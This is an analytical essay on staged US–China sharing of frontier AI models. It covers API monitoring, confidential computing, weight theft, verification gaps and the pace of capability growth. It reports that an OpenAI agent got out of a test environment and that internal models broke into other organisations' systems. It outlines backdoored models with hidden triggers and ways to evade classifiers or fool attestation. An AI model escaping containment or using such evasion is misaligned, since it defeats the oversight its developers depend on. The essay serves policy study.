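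A provider can store the text of every request and answer, along with the time, account, payment details and network address. Many AI companies also run classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a company could easily add AI research to its forbidden uses, but would find it very hard to prove to outside inspectors that it was monitoring everything. At the API step, the leader's own company does the monitoring and has no inspectors to convince, so the leader could bar the rival from using the model for frontier AI research and enforce the rule with tools that companies already have.

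The provider can record what users ask and what the model answers, but not what users do with the answers. An engineer who asks for faster matrix multiplication code may want it for weather forecasting or for training a new model. If someone splits a forbidden project into many questions that each seem harmless, a classifier may never flag any of them.

Logs also identify an account, but not necessarily the person behind it. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's rules have tied eligibility to a user's location and a company's ownership, and access from an excluded region can lead to an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Chinese customers have got around earlier versions of these rules. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly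 used overseas entities and cloud services. Smaller users can buy access from brokers, whose trade has grown quickly, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026).

*Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, that 5 to 7 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. The figure covers every kind of breach, and Chinese users account for only part of it, but it shows that the company often finds breaches after it has taken the money.

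In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Each account might not have looked suspicious on its own, so the provider had to link them to see the pattern.

If customers used an official channel in which Beijing registered each company and answered for its conduct, the leading state could more easily trace a violation to a named company and ask Beijing to act.

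### Cutting off access, and what the recipient keeps

A provider can disable an account in seconds, but that may not end the access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the security risks of letting outside evaluators test closed models. Two of these risks, stolen credentials and access that outlasts the permission for it, apply to any customer and would be common in a country with thousands of approved users.

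Providers also ban users by mistake. 袁 reports that Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and upheld 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, or about one in ten. Individual users can open another account, but if a large Chinese bank were wrongly banned under an agreement between governments, Beijing might take it for a breach. The two sides would therefore need rules for warnings and appeals before the service began.

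The recipient keeps whatever the model has already produced. Code still works after the service ends. A list of flaws in someone else's software stays useful until the owner fixes them, and engineers who have learned to work with a strong model can apply the same habits to a weaker one. A customer can also train its own model on the answers it has collected, which is called distillation. In June 2026, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of doing this on a massive scale, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026).

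### How hosted deployment would protect the weights

Encryption protects a file while it sits on a disk or travels over a network. To run a model, though, a chip normally has to decrypt the weights, and whoever operates the machine can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is a hardware feature that shuts the operator out of the part of the machine where the decrypted data is. Remote attestation gives a distant party proof of what software a chip is running. In a hosted deployment the two would work together roughly as follows:

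1. The leader sends an encrypted copy of the weights and keeps the key.
2. When a server at the site starts up, its chip computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret code that the manufacturer put into it.
4. The leader checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the fingerprints against those of the software it has approved.
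5. If everything matches, the leader releases the key to the protected part of the machine, where the model runs. The key can expire after a set time, so that the server has to go through the process again.

The proof covers the chip and its software but doesn't identify who is sending the requests. It also depends on the secret code inside the chip. Anyone who extracted that code could make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one, and the leader would send it the key.

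Much of the technology for these checks is already on the market. Processors, AI chips and network chips can show third parties that they are genuine, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). In a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, each side inspected the code and then ran it on private data without revealing the data to the other.

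Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to keep out a great power, and if the United States or China tried hard to break it, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". A frontier model is a commercial product that a great power would very much want, so Harack's view of commercial models offers little reassurance here.

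Past failures of such hardware support this doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security technology. Engineers can patch software but usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon, so they may have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips would cost $120 billion, or $30,000 each. At that price, replacing 10,000 chips at a hosted site would cost $300 million.

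The two sides would also have to agree on whose chips to use. If they use Nvidia's, the rival has to trust an American manufacturer. Huawei has its own version of confidential computing, but an American government that suspects Huawei of working with Beijing would have little reason to trust a signature from a Huawei chip.

### What physical possession changes

A state that has the servers on its own soil can open them, attach probes and take its time, whereas a thief attacking an API provider has to get in over the network, past defenders who may notice. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that physical access might let a state extract protected data or add code that changes how the system behaves.

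The usual remedy is to monitor the machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical tools were not yet feasible, but that access for inspectors could often take their place. A later draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also begins by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant checks. For hosted deployment, this means stationing the leader's staff beside the servers and using cameras and sealed enclosures. If the rival owns the building and will not admit foreigners, the leader can rely only on checks built into the chips.

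Misuse of an API leaves a record on the leader's machines, but theft of the weights from a hosted site might leave none. A rival that had stolen the weights would have good reason to keep using the official service and passing inspections. The leader could then treat years of perfect conduct as a reason to share the weights, even though the rival already had them.

The leader would also learn less about how the rival uses the model, because hosting lets the rival keep its requests at home, which is much of its appeal to the rival. A compromise is to run a classifier inside the protected hardware. Both governments would vet the code beforehand, and the classifier would report only whether the requests had broken a rule. Baker and colleagues point out that such a small output could carry little secret information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)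 proposes recording evidence of all data entering or leaving a cluster, at the data centre's connection to the outside world. Neither side would have to trust the other's processors, but someone would still have to analyse the evidence to determine whether the activity was allowed.

It is easier to check that the servers have not been moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection as relatively established. It also describes a newer method that times a chip's replies to trusted servers nearby. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip can be no more than about 100 kilometres away.

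The supplier can end a hosted deployment simply by no longer renewing the keys. This works if the protection has held, but it does not affect any copy that has already leaked.

### Once the rival has the weights

Once the rival has the weights, it can copy them, train the model to stop refusing requests, and use it without leaving any record the leader can see. To check on that use, the leader would have to watch every group of chips in the rival's country that could run the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If an American frontier model needed about 64 chips, the minimum that Kimi K3's developer recommends for that model, a data centre just under that size could run roughly 150 copies.

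Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can keep control of the facilities they know about, but that finding hidden ones becomes intractable as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Harack and colleagues expect checks on transferred resources to improve somewhat over the next few years, but they think the risk of misuse by the recipient will continue to limit such transfers.

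### What the rival risks by accepting

API access lets the leader learn about the rival's economy. A bank that asks for help with its software reveals where the software is weak, and a laboratory's questions reveal what it is working on. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways a leading state could exploit countries that depend on its models, which include copying their data, degrading or cutting off the service, withholding the best capabilities, and building its own values into the models. The list concerns middle-sized countries, but China would face the same risks with a more hostile supplier. The provider can promise to delete requests, but the customer has no ordinary way to check that it has.

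Recent bans show how users experience a cut-off. Users who verified their identity with Russian documents say that Anthropic then blocked their accounts, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). EconoTimes notes that some people who showed Chinese passports report the same, while others kept their access. One Chinese user in 袁's article had held an account for over a year and was prepared to lose it for being Chinese, but was banned because the system mistook the user for a child. A government could negotiate better treatment, but it could not be sure of getting it in a crisis, when it would need the service most.

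A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code when a request mentions a particular company, or to do worse work on military questions, and to behave normally otherwise. Testing might never find the trigger. In nuclear arms control, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming from a missile and agree on what they had found. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent, because methods for examining a model's internal workings don't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

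Pakistani officials had a similar fear when the United States considered sharing control technology to help secure their nuclear arsenal. They worried that it might let Washington disable their weapons, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody found a way to settle the question. The Soviet Union had received basic designs for similar devices in the 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, and those were simple enough to explain. A country can build a simple design itself and understand every part of it, but nobody, including the developer, can understand a frontier model's weights in that way.

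### Knowing which model is on the other end

A rival with API access sees only text, so it has to infer from that text whether the answers come from the model it was promised. *API-TAIL* (2026) offers ordinary customers a test that scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the promised model had written it. Differences in settings between honest providers make a whole batch of answers more or less surprising together, whereas a substitute model writes individual answers that look odd under any setting. When a provider took one answer in ten from a substitute model, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 7 per cent on all 26 honest services.

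However, the customer needs a copy of the promised model to compute those scores. The experiment used Qwen and Gemma, whose weights anyone can download, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also assumes that the auditor has a faithful copy. An American customer could use these methods on a Chinese company's API, but a Chinese customer could not use them on a closed American model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider might also evade detection by recognising test questions and answering them with the real model, or by mixing real and substitute answers at random.

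The rival's best protection against being given a different model from the one promised may be to ask for an old one. If an offer covers whatever the leader's company sold to the public a year earlier, the rival can save the public model's answers while it is on sale, through a third country if necessary, and later compare them with the answers it gets under the deal. This check is weaker than a test with the weights, but it would expose a crude substitution. Attestation could be a better check, and Harack suggests that customers could use it to confirm exactly which model they are using.

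Neither method shows whether the leader has a better model than the one it shares. Baker and colleagues separate a rule to share one's best model from a rule to share a named model, because the first also requires proof that the model outperforms all the developer's others. The rival would need a complete list of the developer's models to check this, and American companies keep some of theirs secret. Harack and colleagues discuss a similar problem with shared research, where a recipient can test what it gets but may be unable to show that nothing is missing.

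A staged offer doesn't have to include the leader's best model, so this gap wouldn't make the offer dishonest, but it does limit how far the offer can calm a race. A government that can't tell whether the other side is six months or two years ahead will tend to plan for two years. Access to last year's model won't change that, though intelligence from the government's own spies might.

### How far hosting eases these worries

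Hosted deployment helps the rival most by protecting it from surveillance. The rival can keep its requests inside its own borders if the site's only outside connection is a narrow one for keys and agreed reports, and if the rival has vetted the code that writes those reports.

Hosting also stops the leader from secretly changing the model. The rival can record the encrypted file's fingerprint, test the model for as long as it likes, and know that the model will be the same tomorrow. The tests could miss hidden behaviour, but a model with no route to the internet could not send anything back to the leader. The rival cannot learn from hosting whether the leader has a better model elsewhere.

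The rival's risk of a sudden cut-off depends on how long each key lasts. With a key that expires every day, the rival is hardly safer than it was with an API. A 90-day key gives the rival up to 90 days to prepare after the leader decides to cut off access, but during that time the leader can't stop misuse at the site. The two governments could at least negotiate this tradeoff by bargaining over a single number, how many days each key lasts.

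### Servers as hostages

The rival also gains leverage when the servers are on its soil. Harack and colleagues compare such a site to an embassy, which the foreign state guards but the host could take by force. The host can also apply pressure by refusing visas for engineers or holding up spare parts at the border.

Placing chips within the rival's reach may make the leader's promises more believable. If Washington cut off the service without cause, Beijing could seize the chips, and the owner of a 10,000-chip site would lose $300 million. That loss, though large for a company, would be trivial to a government deciding whether to exploit a lead in AI, and it would shrink as newer chips appeared. The encrypted weights would be worth more than the chips if Beijing thought it could break the protection.

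The leader would prepare for seizure of the site. For shared facilities, Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data. This right protects the weights and reduces what the rival can hold. A cautious leader would also keep the site small and run an older model there. Stronger precautions against seizure make the site less reassuring to the rival.

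A third country can hold the machines instead, so the rival can't use them as leverage and loses most of its opportunity to tamper with them. Harack and colleagues propose neutral data centres partly so that a state that breaks an agreement loses the computing power it has placed there. In staged sharing, both sides could put chips in the same neutral site, so that each would lose something by leaving the agreement. Patell and Guest's escrow proposal works on the same principle.

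### What the two sides could check today

A cautious government can now find out most of what it would want to know about an API customer, but it can't yet get most of the information it would want about hosted or transferred weights.

| Claim | Possible now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| API requests stay within the rules | Largely, from the provider's own logs | A reliable link between accounts and real users |
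| An API serves the promised model | For models with public weights | Attestation that a rival would trust, for closed models |
| Hosted servers are where they should be | Yes, by visits or video | Automatic location checks |
| Hosted chips run only approved software | Against ordinary attackers | Hardware that can resist a great power |
| No one has copied the hosted weights | Partly, with staff and cameras on site | Tamper-proof enclosures that both sides have vetted |
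| The model has no hidden behaviour | No | Conclusive ways to examine a model's workings |
| The leader has no better model | No | A full account of the leader's large-scale computing |
| The rival uses transferred weights as agreed | No | Monitoring of every group of chips able to run them |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready for use, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. It cites an earlier judgement that the strictest kind of audit, designed to catch active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about monitoring devices attached to chips, if engineers solve a long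 list of problems. Until then, the most readily available methods are whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. Both rely on people who would be taking a serious risk in either country, and probably a greater one in China.

Developing these tools together might be a sensible early form of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* finds verification research relatively suitable for rivals to work on together, but warns that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure. A joint project wouldn't give the rival a frontier model, and its results are needed before the hosting step can safely begin.

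### Whether the steps test the same kind of trust

API access tests whether the rival follows rules while the leader is watching, and the leader can end the service the same day. Hosted deployment tests whether the rival will leave secured hardware alone when it might be able to open it undetected. Once the rival has the weights, the leader can no longer monitor how they are used or withdraw access. Good behavior under API monitoring therefore provides very little evidence of what the rival would do with the weights.

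Different people would also make the decisions at each stage. The API's users would be mostly companies and universities, which want the service to continue. An attempt to take the weights from a hosted site would probably come from an intelligence agency. Once the weights were shared, the army would have the strongest interest in using them, unmonitored, for purposes the country's leader had forbidden. Two years of good behavior by Alibaba's programmers would be weak evidence of how the agency or the army would behave.

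Some of what the leader learns does carry over to later steps. The leader can report a violation by a Chinese company to Beijing and see whether the government investigates, denies everything or punishes the company. The response shows whether Beijing is able and willing to control its own companies, both of which the leader would need at every later step. A few violations that Beijing handled well might reassure the leader more than no violations at all.

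The leader could also learn more from the hosting step by using an old model, whose theft would do little harm, and adding seals that the rival doesn't know about. If the seals were intact after a year, the leader would have some evidence of how the rival behaves when it thinks no one can see. This evidence would be limited, because a patient agency would leave an old model alone and wait for a better one. If the rival found the seals, it would also learn that the leader had been monitoring it secretly.

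## Whether trust can grow as fast as AI improves

Testing a rival with an old model takes time, and AI keeps improving while the leader waits for the result. A staged offer can become obsolete in two ways. The rival may catch up with the shared model, so access to it no longer gives the rival enough reason to behave well. Or AI may improve so much that the trust the rival earned with weaker models is not enough to justify sharing the next ones.

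Avoiding both problems at once is hard. If the leader keeps sharing one fixed model, the temptation to misuse it stays roughly constant, but the reward soon disappears. Regularly replacing the model with newer ones preserves the reward, but gives the rival a more dangerous tool every few months, even though neither government has decided to move to the next step.

### How fast models are improving

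The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at roughly eight points, so a year brings nearly two improvements of that size. Another common measure is how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete. That time has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold during a one-year test of the rival's conduct.

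Better training methods can also help a rival short of chips match the leader's models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could train an equally capable model a year later with a sixth of the computing power. Suppose the leader had 11 times as much computing power as the rival, the ratio Anthropic cites for tighter export controls, and both sides knew the same training methods. The rival could then match each of the leader's models about 16 months later, because efficiency would improve 11-fold in that time (6^1.34 ≈ 11).

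Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first main stage of its training. OpenAI published its own figures in November 2026 as log-perplexity, where lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

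OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what those capabilities will be. Models would cross that range in less than seven weeks at the new rate, compared with 11 months at the old one.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous commentary, offers a more mundane explanation for the jump. It points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is temporary, because OpenAI is catching up to where it should have been.

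There is a similar disagreement about Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study that found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

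The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, suspects that Anthropic's speed-up is a late version of OpenAI's. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and then stayed about constant. Epoch AI also dates the general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found no acceleration on one of its four measures. If they are right, progress is fast but isn't steadily accelerating. That would make planning easier, though a model would still change a great deal during a year of probation.

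### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. It also reports that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by only four months, or eight points on the index, since January 2026. Eight points in four months is 24 a year, which suggests that progress in 2026 has been faster than the two-year average. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also puts the lag of Chinese open models at four months. But the gap may be about to widen, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a figure of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

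Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Rogelberg (2026) reported in April that China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, which rate chatbots against one another. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. These gaps are hard to convert into months because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up.

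The gap also varies by ability. In July, British and American government institutes tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A tool for cyber defence might therefore stay valuable to China much longer than a general model of the same age, but it would also be among the riskiest things to share.

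All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Charts that Anthropic published in December show three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, the last well ahead of the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but the American lead could still be several months longer than released models indicate.

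### What diplomacy produced in 2026

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The last official one was in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another.

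Turning the May agreement into anything more definite took about four months. Shortly before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) noted a report that the AI discussion might not happen. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary and head of the American delegation, had just ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause". The think tank asked for five results: an emergency channel, a definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, a working group on slowing development, a joint declaration that safety research should be public, and a statement by the two presidents.

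After Trump and Xi met later that month, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These roughly match the first and third items on the list.

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. In Lima two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons,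 according to a student essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). The Shenzhen promise is broader than the Lima one but less firmly recorded.

The six months from May to November produced a channel, a dialogue and an oral understanding, none of which lets either country use the other's models or inspect its data centres. In the same period, the best score on Epoch's index would have risen by seven points at the two-year average rate, or by 12 at the faster rate. That diplomatic progress wasn't slow by the usual standards, since even the quick exchanges of 1963 and 1991 followed years of talks.

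Rapid progress in AI may also speed up diplomacy by frightening people. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the Center for American Progress thinks the shock helped to bring the two governments into talks. According to Xiao, engineers contained one of those intrusions with help from an open Chinese model. A few more incidents might do more for cooperation than years of conferences. The think tank adds that the talks require shared self-interest, not mutual trust, which is true of an incident channel. But a leader about to hand over weights would need to know whether the rival would keep an agreement even when it could gain by cheating, and fear can make both governments want an agreement without making either more likely to keep it in that situation.

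### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that China trails by eight months, that both countries improve at the same speed, and that the United States needs 12 months to judge China's conduct at each step.

If the leader shares its newest model and never replaces it, China's own models match it after eight months, four months before the first verdict. If the shared model is already three months old, they match it after five. With rolling access to models three months old, China always has something five months better than its own work. In general,

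advantage from a fixed model = gap − age at the start − months since the start

advantage from rolling access = gap − age of the models shared

The next table applies both rules to several gaps. The shortest and longest gaps Epoch AI has found since 2023 are four and 14 months, and 24 months is the top of the range Anthropic hopes for by 2028. Every row starts with a model that is three months old.

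| Gap | A fixed model loses its value after | Before a 12-month verdict? | Advantage from rolling access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | Yes | 1 month |
| 8 months | 5 months | Yes | 5 months |
| 14 months | 11 months | Yes | 11 months |
| 24 months | 21 months | No | 21 months |

China's own models would catch up with a fixed model before the leader had judged the step, unless the gap was far larger than it is now or the leader could judge a step in less than five months. With a gap of eight months, rolling access to six-month-old models would give China models only two months ahead of its own, which may not justify the surveillance that comes with an American API.

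### What rolling access doesn't solve

Rolling access is valuable to the rival because the leader's models are ahead of its own, but it may help the rival catch up. If Chinese engineers use the shared models to speed up their own research and China's lag behind the leader falls from eight months to five, the shared models will be two months ahead of China's own instead of five. The leader could restore the five-month advantage by sharing newer models, but it would then be rewarding the rival for catching up.

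The two sides would also have to agree on when a model's age begins. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, a model released three months ago is already nine months old, which in the example is older than China's own best. The two sides would have to count from the company's first use of the model, a date that an outsider can't easily check.

A more serious problem is that rolling access raises the stakes even when the leader offers no new step. After a year, the rival would be using a model 14 to 24 points above the one it started with, roughly two to three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the value of misusing the model doubles over that year, a rival that plans to cheat does better to wait, as in the earlier example of fast-rising stakes.

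The leader could hold the stakes steady by tightening the terms as the models improve. It might halve the cap on copies each year or refuse more kinds of request. That would keep the test informative, but the rival's allowance would shrink every year despite its good behaviour. The rival would still get some of the benefit if better models more than made up for the lower cap.

A rival's record can also become irrelevant when a new model has an entirely new ability. A rival that spent 2025 using an American model to write accounting software had little chance to show how it would use a model that finds flaws in other countries' power grids. When such a model appears, the leader has to start testing the rival again for that ability, even if it trusts the rival with everything else.

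### Tying steps to capabilities instead of dates

The leader could tie each step to what models can do rather than to dates. Under a capability ceiling, for example, the rival would get the newest model that can't break into well-defended networks unaided, and nothing more capable until its record justified raising the ceiling. This keeps the stakes within a known range while the test runs. But once the shared models reach the ceiling, rolling access becomes access to a fixed model, which loses its value to the rival as soon as the rival's own models are equally capable.

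Alternatively, the leader could share a model that is a fixed amount more capable than the rival's best. The offer would then stay attractive however fast AI advanced. But a rival that improved its own models faster would also receive better ones from the leader, so the arrangement would give it an incentive to race.

Either design needs measurements that both governments accept. China Focus recommends that engineers from both countries agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities before their governments decide how to respond to the results, and says commercial aviation built its safety record this way. It suggests three red lines: AI that improves itself without human approval, helps design weapons of mass destruction, or carries out cyberattacks on its own. Beijing has shown some interest too. A Chinese state television post, which the Center for American Progress discusses, called for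 distinguishing real security threats from mere technological competition.

Model abilities are getting harder to measure, though, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A ceiling also works only for abilities that someone thought to test, and Pachocki warns that developers may not yet be testing for the next important ones. A cautious leader would therefore keep each new model to itself for a few months, even if the model passed every agreed test.

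### Checking faster with AI

AI could shorten the time it takes to judge whether a rival can be trusted. A provider's own models could read every request in the rival's logs and link accounts that behave alike, work that would otherwise occupy a large team of analysts. Heavy use by AI agents would also produce more transactions each month, so the provider would probably catch careless cheats sooner.

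But the leader spends most of the 12 months in the example waiting rather than reading. It wants to see how the rival behaves during a crisis over Taiwan, after a change of government, or when it first gets a model worth stealing, and faster analysis doesn't make those events happen sooner. Governments also need time to argue about an ambiguous case. If the leader's own AI had produced the accusation, Beijing would have an easy reason to reject it.

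Current models are weakest at the judgement this work requires. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They do much better when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. So AI might soon be able to quickly check whether a server has run unapproved code, but still be bad at judging whether a foreign government can be trusted.

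Even if AI cut the time needed to reach a verdict from 12 months to six, the verdict on a fixed model three months old would still arrive a month too late in the main example. Faster verdicts would help with rolling access, though, because less would change between the conduct and the decision based on it.

### Slowing the frontier

The companies could develop AI more slowly instead of building trust faster. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing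 each threshold, but the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

OpenAI favours perplexity as the shared measure, as Pachocki had suggested a week earlier. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures, but arguing that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own safety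 problems. They could also use the pause to find better training methods.

Different companies' models are also hard to compare. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Davidmanheim points out that this makes Anthropic's perplexity per token look lower, so its models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Chinese companies split text in their own ways, so a limit that included them would need a measure that doesn't depend on tokens, such as loss per character on an agreed set of documents.

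Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the limit but prefer other ways of slowing down. They think a company could game the perplexity measure unless competent auditors checked its training methods and data. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could break the limit and quickly catch up to where it would have been. They would also restrict research into better pretraining methods. In an agreement between rivals, a large stock of unused methods increases the gain from cheating and leaves the other side less time to respond.

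If American companies alone slowed down, a staged offer would lose its value sooner. A six-month halt would cut their lead from eight months to two, and rolling access to models three months old would then give China something worse than its own. If both countries advanced at half speed, China would need 16 months to cover what now takes eight, so the newest American model at the start would still be worth having at the 12-month verdict. A model already three months old at the start would be worth having for only ten months. For it to remain useful until the verdict, both countries would have to slow to about 42 per cent of their present speed.

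Slowdowns so far have been much smaller and were the companies' own decisions. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its AI agents got out of a test environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Six weeks is useful for fixing a company's security, but it is too short to learn much about a foreign government.

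A joint slowdown would also need some of the trust and inspection that staged sharing is supposed to build. The slowdown and the sharing could perhaps develop together, with access to American models as part of China's reward for keeping to a limit. Otherwise, the United States would be relying on a second difficult agreement to give staged sharing time to work.

### Why speed can also help

Fast progress makes transferring weights less risky in one respect. Suppose the leader hands over its best weights when it is eight months ahead. It can never take them back, but China would have built something as good within about eight months anyway. After that, the transferred weights add little to what China can do. The leader meanwhile has newer models, which give China a reason to keep complying.

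This partly answers the objection that a rival has no reason to behave once it has the weights, because while AI keeps improving there is always a later transfer to withhold. With a gap of eight months and the leader's newest weights delivered each time, the schedule affects how much the rival has to lose:

| Time between deliveries | Advantage just before the next delivery | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
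| 3 months | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | None for the last 4 months | 2.7 months |

With yearly deliveries, China would get no benefit from the deal a third of the time, and that is when it would be most tempted to cheat. More frequent deliveries would keep China benefiting but give the leader less time to examine its conduct between them.

The leader could reduce its risk by sharing older weights. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by only about four months, so a six-month-old American model is, for most purposes, little better than what anyone can download. The United States would therefore give up little general capability by sharing its weights, but China would also have little reason to be grateful for them.

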